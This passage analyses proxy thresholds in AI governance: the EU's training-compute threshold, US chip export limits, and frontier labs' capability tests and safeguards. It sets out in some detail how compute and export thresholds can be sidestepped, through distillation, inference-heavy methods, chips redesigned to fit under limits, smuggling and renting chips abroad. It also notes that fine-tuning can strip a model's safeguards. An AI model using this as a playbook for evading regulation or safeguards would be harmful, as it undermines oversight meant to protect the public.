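The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. This lets the Commission correct underinclusion, but only for models it has already noticed, because developers below the threshold have no duty to notify it.

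The duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement powers began a year later. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines with the same maximum as those for undisclosed chatbots. The summer's amendment to the Act left these duties on schedule too, according to the National Law Review.

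### What a mistake costs

A developer whose model crosses one of these thresholds has to report, test and document, but can still release the model afterwards, although the EU can intervene later. This makes an overinclusive threshold much easier to defend than an overinclusive account ban.

Suppose that the EU threshold catches ten unremarkable models for each one at the frontier, and that compliance costs two million euros per model. By the break-even ratio from the first section, the rule is worth having if scrutiny of each frontier model prevents more than 20 million euros of expected harm. That is a low bar for anyone who takes the risk of a biological attack seriously. If models above the threshold were banned instead, each harmless model would lose its entire commercial value, and the bar might be a hundred times higher.

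A false alarm also takes up the regulator's time. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models for the Commission has 36 people. Like arXiv's moderators, they can examine cases closely only if the rule sends them few enough.

Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a safe one. A dangerous model just below the threshold may get no official scrutiny before release, and the regulator may not know that it exists. This is a reason to set the threshold low, but not so low that staff cannot examine the models above it.

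### Counting a small model that learned from a large one

Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one, a form of *distillation*. The small model gains much of the larger one's skill with far less compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

The Commission's guidelines set out which operations count toward the small model's total training compute. Suppose company A trained a teacher with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Company B pays to use the teacher and trains a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the teacher generated.

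The formula gives $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the student's own training. Company B must also count the compute used to generate the text, unless the text is publicly accessible. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, about a third of what training on one takes, so generating a trillion tokens with a trillion-parameter model takes about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

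| Item | FLOP | Counts towards the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | No |
| Training the student | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes |
| Writing one trillion tokens with the teacher | $2 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes |
| **Student's total** | $5 \times 10^{24}$ | **Half the threshold** |

The student model's training compute is below the threshold, so company B has nothing to report, even though most of the student's ability may come from a model trained with twelve times the threshold amount.

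The result depends on details that have little to do with danger. If company B used the teacher to generate ten trillion tokens and kept only the best tenth, it would also have to count the compute used for the discarded text. Generation would then take $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the student's total of $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ would be well above the threshold. If company B published all the generated text, it could leave out the compute used to generate it, because the Commission reasons that nobody may be able to tell such text from other public data. The total for the same student would then be $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

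If company A had made the student itself, the outcome might differ again. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, so it might regard the student as a version of the teacher. It is unclear whether it would do so for a student with entirely new parameters.

A separate rule covers companies that train someone else's model further. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, and responsible for it, if it adds more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the original posed a systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified version does too. For company A's teacher, a third is $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so another company could use nearly four times the Act's own threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP to modify it without taking on any duties. If the modifier does not know the original's compute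 and cannot estimate it, the limit drops to a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, one-twelfth as much.

The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications would use a third of the original model's training compute, and that the rule was mainly for the future. It reasoned that a change of that size would significantly alter the model's risk, but much smaller changes can too. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples, can remove a model's safeguards. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a threshold for fine-tuning of $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and a cost of more than 10 million dollars, so it would also have missed cheap fine-tuning.

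### How many models cross the threshold

At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number at about 30 in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The number added each year also grows, because companies spend more on training and each dollar buys more operations.

If the count had risen at a constant percentage rate from 30 towards that range, it would now be between 50 and 85. Nobody outside the companies can give the exact figure, since most developers no longer publish their training compute. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months, which would put the total inside the range or above it. At the forecast median, each of the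 36 people in the Commission's unit would have between four and five models to follow, on average, by the end of 2028.

Most of those models would be far behind the frontier by then. The forecast also included a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Only 14 to 16 new models a year would meet it from 2025 to 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. According to Ansari, it also recommended raising the fixed threshold to $10^{26}$. This tenfold increase would help less than one might expect, because the median forecast is still 81 models above $10^{26}$ at the end of 2028.

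Bertuzzi wrote that EU governments had also urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. In September 2026, Ansari still listed $10^{25}$ as the threshold in force.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes ways a developer could get a capable model without crossing a threshold. Reusing an existing model, as in distillation, can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Expanding a small trained model into a larger one takes 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger one from scratch. When the paper was written, neither the American nor the European rule dealt clearly with these cases. The Commission's guidelines, published a few months later, partly fixed this. Developers who build on existing parameters must now add the compute that produced them, so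 little compute goes uncounted when a model is expanded. As the worked example showed, the compute used to train a teacher model still doesn't count toward the student's total.

Training compute also doesn't show what the operations were used for. Around 2024, developers began to use *reasoning training*, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns to work through them at length. Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute, but the score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. Spending the same extra compute on ordinary training would have changed almost nothing.

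European developers have to count reasoning training, but each operation counts the same whatever it achieves. A model with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of ordinary training and $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ of reasoning training totals $9.6 \times 10^{24}$, which is below the $10^{25}$ threshold. A model with $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ of ordinary training alone is above it, although it is probably much worse at mathematics and programming. The guidelines also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which grade the main model's answers during training. OpenAI's researchers credited such a grader with much of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

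A developer can also use less compute in training and more in *inference*, the computation a model does each time it answers. For example, the developer can have a smaller model try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can make up for roughly 100 times less training compute. A capability that would need $10^{26}$ operations of training might then need $10^{24}$, a tenth of the European threshold. None of the American, European or British rules that Ansari reviewed attaches any duty to inference.

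This way out is more attractive to people who need fewer answers. Suppose an ordinary answer costs one cent, so an intensive one costs between one and ten dollars. A company that serves a million answers a day would pay at least a million dollars a day, and would be better off training the larger model and filing the reports. Someone who wants help with a single cyberattack might need a thousand answers, which would cost 10,000 dollars or less. As with the bot rule, leaving the proxy class can be cheapest for the people a regulator most wants to reach. Tools complicate the count further, because a model will do much better if it can search the web and run code.

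### Harm from small models

Puri (2026), of the American research institute RAND, asked in *Small models, big threats* how much computing power people would need to cause harm with models too small for anyone to think of regulating by size. He broke past cases, including automated posting around the Brexit referendum and a fraud that cost companies millions of dollars, into the text, images and audio that an AI model would have to produce. He then measured how much computation models with under 30 billion parameters needed to produce each piece.

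Nearly all the campaigns would run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip, would provide more compute than his highest estimate for any campaign, and he found that someone could buy ten second-hand for several thousand dollars. By the Commission's formula, training a model with seven billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a sixteenth of the European threshold.

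Puri did not run any campaigns, so his figures show only that the hardware is obtainable, not that the schemes would work. He acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, but other researchers' experiments make it plausible. In one, models with seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Small models are also improving quickly. Among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to reach a given test score fell about tenfold in a year.

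Regulators could not fix this by lowering the threshold. Puri found that ordinary tasks, such as predicting protein structures or training a system that recommends products, each needed more computation than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to block the campaigns would block these tasks first. The Commission lists a model with only one billion parameters that took $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, so a training threshold that covered Puri's small models would also cover a large part of the industry.

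His cases are a weaker objection to the thresholds as they stand. Voice-cloning fraud and networks of fake accounts are existing crimes that a small model makes cheaper. The thresholds target abilities that no earlier model had, and those have usually appeared first in the largest models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion article in Transformer, calls these "anticipated" risks and concedes that compute is a poor guide to harms such as fake sexual images. But a dangerous ability does not stay in the largest models. Researchers have estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a language model to a given level every nine months. At that pace, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take about $6 \times 10^{24}$ in three years, which is below the European threshold.

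### Critics and defenders

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, made the best-known case against rules based on training compute in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable because developers keep finding ways to improve a model without raising its measured training compute. She considered the thresholds governments had written shortsighted and likely to fail.

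Heim and Koessler agree with much of this, and call compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. But they reply that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. They think it should serve as a first filter, so that the regulator learns which models exist and their developers have to look for dangers. What developers must do after that should depend on closer examination of the model. On this view, catching some harmless models is an expected drawback of the filter, as it is when a screening test sends healthy patients for a scan.

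The disagreement narrows when we consider what a rule requires once a model crosses the threshold. Hooker's objection would be very strong against a ban on large models, but it is weaker against the American executive order, which mostly required reports. The EU's rule falls in between. A developer above the threshold must assess and reduce risks even if no one has found a danger, and must keep doing so unless the Commission accepts its rebuttal. Defending the threshold as a first filter also doesn't address the dangerous models it misses, just as a good follow-up scan doesn't help sick people whom the screening test overlooked.

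The Commission's wider count now looks like a better choice than Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run. Their advice was reasonable in 2024, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the main run's compute and at most about 14%. But Epoch AI later estimated that the compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. The wider count is harder to carry out, because a developer may struggle to work out how much of its generated text ended up in the final training data.

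Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep the thresholds but improve them. They propose that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because general performance measurably improves at about that point. For reused models, regulators would adjust for reductions in compute of up to a factor of ten. In the worked example, multiplying the student's compute by ten would raise it from $5 \times 10^{24}$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$, and the rule would then apply.

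That seems right for a good copy of a frontier model, but the same factor would also catch a poor copy. Each correction is an average over many models, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. The adjusted number would track ability more closely, but it would also lead to arguments between companies and regulators over which factor applies, which a simple count avoids.

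The experts whom Governor Newsom asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047 took a similar middle position in their June 2025 report. In his veto message, he had questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and size of training at all, or only on a system's actual risks. The experts found compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, but thought it worked best combined with others. They were sceptical of general thresholds based on a developer's size, since a small company can produce an influential model. Three months later, the legislature passed SB 53, which uses compute to decide which developers it covers and revenue to decide which of them have the heaviest duties.

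### Other ways to draw the boundary

A relative threshold would keep the number of models manageable, but it needs information that regulators may not have. Setting it at a tenth of the largest training run, for example, requires knowing the size of that run, which companies keep secret. Developers also need to know their duties when they book their chips, and a competitor's record run months later could change those duties. A regulator could deal with this by announcing a fixed number each year, based on the notices it received the year before. The Commission can already change the European number without a new law. In California, a state agency must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

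Whether the compute threshold should rise depends on which models regulators want to catch. It should rise with the frontier if the target is the most advanced models, as the EU's definition implies, but fall if the target is any model that can help someone make a weapon, because better algorithms let developers produce that ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler give reasons for both and conclude that the right direction is not obvious. Raising the threshold would release models from scrutiny without making them safer. That may be acceptable for a model that experts have examined for two years and found harmless, but much less so for one that nobody has examined because its developer was below the threshold from the start.

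Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations instead. A law might cover every company that spends more than a certain amount a year on developing AI, whatever it trains. Regulators would not have to decide whether to count a student model together with its teacher, or how to weigh computation used for reasoning training against computation used for ordinary training. Companies also could not escape the law by splitting their work into many small runs. California and New York partly take this approach by using a revenue test. Unlike a spending test, it exempts a new company that has raised several billion dollars but sells nothing from the heaviest duties, even if the company trains one of the largest models in the world. Any test of company size would still miss a small company that distils a frontier model cheaply.

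Thresholds could also trigger tests of what a model can do, which track danger more closely than compute does but have limits of their own. Transformer's article describes a scheme in which developers test every model above the threshold and face restrictions only if the tests find something dangerous. It argues that testing all models would cost start-ups more than any threshold does and would mostly confirm that harmless models are harmless. This is a persuasive argument against testing every model, but a regulator could still test some below the threshold. Each year it could examine a random sample of them, along with any that score unusually well for their size, to estimate how many dangerous models the threshold misses.

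## Chip export limits and products designed to fit under them

A government that cannot see which AI models a foreign laboratory trains may still be able to control which chips the laboratory buys. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) listed the uses the government wanted to prevent, including nuclear weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. A year later the bureau added the training of frontier AI models that could help with any of these.

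Older controls generally applied only when an American exporter knew that its goods would help a weapons programme. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence research, makes that hard to know. A university's chips could train a translation model one week and simulate a missile's flight the next. Officials therefore regulate a proxy class, every chip above certain specifications bound for China, to reach the target class of military and frontier AI work. At first, they reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial.

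### Rating a chip

The rules rate chips by *total processing performance* (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length}.$$

Bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each value. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives a similar rating whichever format a manufacturer advertises. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It performs 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and the H20's is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

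| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Over | Over |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Under | Over |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 | Over | Over |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Under | Under |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 | Over | Over |

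### Slower links

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its performance reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The link speed figure comes from the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Link speed matters because developers split a large model across thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to one another.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip that failed either one was exempt. Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's full performance but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

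The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). To compensate for the slower links, its engineers wrote low-level code that reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing communication, so about 15% of the units did no training arithmetic. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at 5.6 million dollars, excluding earlier research and experiments. By the European formula from the previous section, counting only the parameters active for each token, this was about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI first released o1, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to o1 on several tests. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has said that it also uses H800s.

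The buyers lost some efficiency and a lot of engineering time, but they could still train strong models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reached much the same view in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which said chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable" training capability.

### Counting silicon

The October 2023 rule dropped the link test and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. Officials worried that buyers would replace one large chip with several small ones, so they added a test based on *performance density*, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its performance density was at least 5.92.

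Exporters may send China some less powerful data-centre chips that fall below these limits, but they must first notify the government and wait 25 days for objections. These chips have either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

These numbers nearly determine the design of the H20. To avoid the band, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need an area of more than 4,000 / 1.6 = 2,500 square millimetres, about three times the largest single piece of silicon that current equipment can print. The TPP therefore has to be below 2,400. Just below that level, the density test requires an area of about 750 square millimetres. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It uses a piece of silicon the size of the H100's, 814 square millimetres, with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled.

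This redesign reduced peak arithmetic speed far more than the earlier ones did. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, so matching the peak arithmetic speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take nearly 13,700 H20s. But the rule did not limit memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Generating each token requires reading the model's parameters from memory. If a model fills 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read it 48 times a second and an H20 57 times. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 would run language models more than 20% faster than the H100. Regulators wrote the limits with training in mind, but the H20 arrived just as reasoning models were leading developers to use much more of their computation to generate answers.

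### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the H20's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

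In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25% share. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. According to Compute Law Blog, a chip qualifies if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory speed is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the H200 as eligible. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 2022 threshold for requiring a licence.

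The conditions partly make up for the higher limit. An exporter must show that it will send China no more than half as much total TPP as it ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A company that had supplied 100,000 H200s to American customers could export 50,000 to China, with as much processing performance as 334,000 H20s. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the buyer to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. These conditions cover the quantity of computing power and who uses it, which a performance limit does not. They also depend on evidence from Chinese buyers, which the 2022 rule treated as unreliable.

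### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smugglers do not need a redesigned chip, because a chip's destination is easy to hide even though its specifications are easy to check. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Washington think tank paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little of the smuggling can be observed. The *Financial Times* later reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban.

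If all 140,000 chips were H100s and ran together for 90 days at half speed, they could perform about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, roughly 50 times the European threshold for risky models. But many of them probably ended up scattered among resellers and small data centres, and the total is less than the 200,000 chips that the American company xAI had assembled in Memphis by early 2025.

Renting chips abroad was simpler and often legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer, who never took possession. Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, trained models this way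 in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in 황's *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (2026).

The *New York Times* counted 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and found that companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them (cited in Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*). The count doesn't measure the share of computing power that Chinese customers used, which could be well above or below a third.

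### From the chip to the customer

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls to rented computing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. Days earlier, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) had reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent capacity abroad before any new restrictions.

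The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main test. Anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The test applies worldwide, including when an operator changes customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

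About 760 H100s have a combined TPP of 12 million. At half their peak speed, they would need ten months to perform $10^{25}$ operations. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 total 32 million TPP, so the rule would cover a cluster like that. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

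The new proxy is the customer's nationality, which fits the American aim better than a chip's link speed did but still covers harmless uses. A Chinese carmaker that rents 1,000 H100s in Brazil to test its driving software is above the limit, although officials may grant it a licence. The limit also seems to apply to all such customers of a data centre combined, so three Chinese start-ups renting 300 chips each would exceed it. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees next.

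The rule also misses some cases. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres and run many separate experiments, though it could not legally combine the sites to train one large model, because the rule adds up sites that share work over a network. A Chinese founder could set up an independent company in Singapore. Because the duty depends on what an exporter or operator knows, a customer who hides its parent company may get through, as a smuggler does.

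### Third countries and their data centres

The United States had already tried regulating third countries more broadly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted the world into three tiers for licensing. The Trump administration dropped it that May, complaining that it reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status", as quoted by the research company Kharon. The November 2026 rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule but adds a licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

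A hospital group in Jakarta that wants its own AI servers must wait for a licence because others in Indonesia have rented chips to Chinese companies. If an American cloud company nearby buys servers, its supplier only has to report the sale.

The operators have more to lose. DayOne, a Singapore company expanding in Malaysia, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, according to Reuters reporting cited in 황 (2026), *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. Reuters believed the customer was ByteDance. DayOne had just raised about 3.7 billion dollars in further financing. If licences are not granted, its lenders bear part of the cost of a rule about Chinese AI. Operators with a wider range of customers can replace the lost business more easily.

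### Gaming cards and the Macintosh of 1999

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in October 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, more than the A100. The 2023 rule exempts chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. The exemption covers the RTX 4080, which has a TPP of about 3,100 and would otherwise be restricted under the density test. Exporters could still send the 4090 to China after giving notice and waiting. Nvidia instead made the RTX 4090 D for Chinese buyers, with 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

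Something similar happened in the 1990s, when the United States limited exports of fast computers. Regulators, who had large scientific machines in mind, rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and restricted sales of those rated above 2,000 to about 50 countries, including China and Russia. In August 1999 Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the limit. Its advertising showed tanks and called it a personal supercomputer. President Clinton had announced a higher limit that July, but the law required a wait of about six months before the change could take full effect. By early 2002 the limit for the same countries was 190,000 MTOPS.

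When the G4 exceeded the limit, it was no more dangerous than a slightly slower computer had been a month before. Ordinary products had reached a limit that nobody had raised in time. A fixed limit is useful for holding a rival back, because the gap between the limit and the best chips widens as those chips improve. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips have a TPP of around 40,000, more than eight times the 4,800 limit. But every few years more gaming cards will exceed the limit too, and officials will have to choose between raising it and restricting consumer goods.

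### Is slower and dearer enough?

Defenders of the controls want China to have less computing power and to pay more for it, and they do not expect to stop every chip. In strategic classification, a person makes one decision, whether to change a feature, but a developer buys computing power by the unit, so a higher price reduces the amount it buys even when evasion succeeds. With a billion dollars, a laboratory could buy about 33,000 chips at 30,000 dollars each, or about 22,000 if smugglers added half to the price. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Lennart Heim argued in *The Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) that controls take time to have an effect because companies keep using chips they bought earlier. DeepSeek had bought its H800s legally during the year when the first rule allowed them, so V3 is better evidence of the gap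 in that rule than of how well export limits work in general.

The critics' best evidence is how Chinese companies responded. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. In comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on its first rule, one critic wrote that the rule had given Chinese suppliers a significant boost. Officials replied that the rule targeted products China could not make itself and that they would adjust it if that changed. It has changed to some extent. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's Ascend 910C at 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of about 12,500, which is five times the H20's. However, Chinese factories have struggled to make such chips in large numbers, and buyers who could get enough of them would have little reason to smuggle Nvidia's.

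Another commenter pointed out that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China. Officials answered that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons need the best chips. That is probably true of some projects, but a military laboratory that needs only a few hundred chips can pay smugglers almost any price for them. A company that wants 100,000 to train a frontier model cannot easily hide the purchase. The controls therefore work better against large-scale AI training than against the weapons research that officials put first in 2022. Export limits on ordinary weapons design would still have to rely on finding out who the buyer is, as they did before.

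## Capability tests and blocked requests in AI misuse safeguards

Unlike a chip exporter, which can ask who a buyer is before shipping, an AI company serves millions of people it knows almost nothing about and has seconds to decide whether to answer each request. To prevent catastrophic misuse, the leading companies test each model before release to see whether it could help someone cause a disaster. If it could, or if they can't tell, they add software that examines each request and blocks some of them. The danger depends on what people would do with the model's help, which the companies can't determine from a test score or the wording of a request.

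### From a threshold to a test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them for catastrophic damage. This wording describes the target class almost directly. Nobody can test directly for this ability, because that would mean letting novices try to build a weapon. Testers instead give the model parts of the work, such as questions about acquiring a virus, and ask specialists to probe it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls some of these exercises "proxy tasks".

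A test score is a more direct sign of danger than the European presumption at $10^{25}$ operations, but it can be too high or too low. Scores from tests checked by software may be too high, since METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its guide *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole. Scores are too low when testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities. Anthropic admitted in a 2024 review of its own testing, kept in its policy record (Anthropic, 2026), that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answers.

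Cybersecurity has firmer numbers because testers can let a model attack a simulated network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from one such test, a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (with a tenth of the others' computing budget) | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
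| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last two models completed the same number of steps on average, but Mythos Preview finished the whole attack three times as often. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that can complete the attack one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time. Models got further when testers gave them more computation, with no sign of levelling off, so failing with one amount of computation is weak evidence that a model would fail with more.

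### When tests cannot clear a model

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had applied to any earlier model. The company had not established that Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold, but the model was clearly better than its predecessor at some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the stricter protections apply to any model that reaches the threshold or that the company has not yet shown to be far enough below it.

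This is a rebuttable presumption that a company applies to its own product. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if later tests cleared the model. It would judge those tests itself, whereas a developer who disputes the European presumption has to persuade the Commission. OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without direct evidence that the agent could help a novice do serious harm.

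When tests can't rule out that a model is dangerous, applying safeguards anyway is sensible if they impose little burden and missing a dangerous model could be disastrous. But if tests can no longer rule out danger for any new model, the capability threshold stops distinguishing between models. Every strong model then gets the safeguards, and the hard choices are about which individual requests to block.

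Tests seem to be losing this power. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a separate threshold, for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a similar problem with METR's tests in November. METR rates a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. On largely software tasks the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Timing people on tasks that long takes days of skilled work for each attempt.

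Models did worse on tasks whose answers no program can check. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Results on checkable tasks are also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

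METR's tests cover AI research, not weapons. But weapons work is probably more like the tasks that are hard to score, since much of it happens in a laboratory and success can take a long time to confirm.

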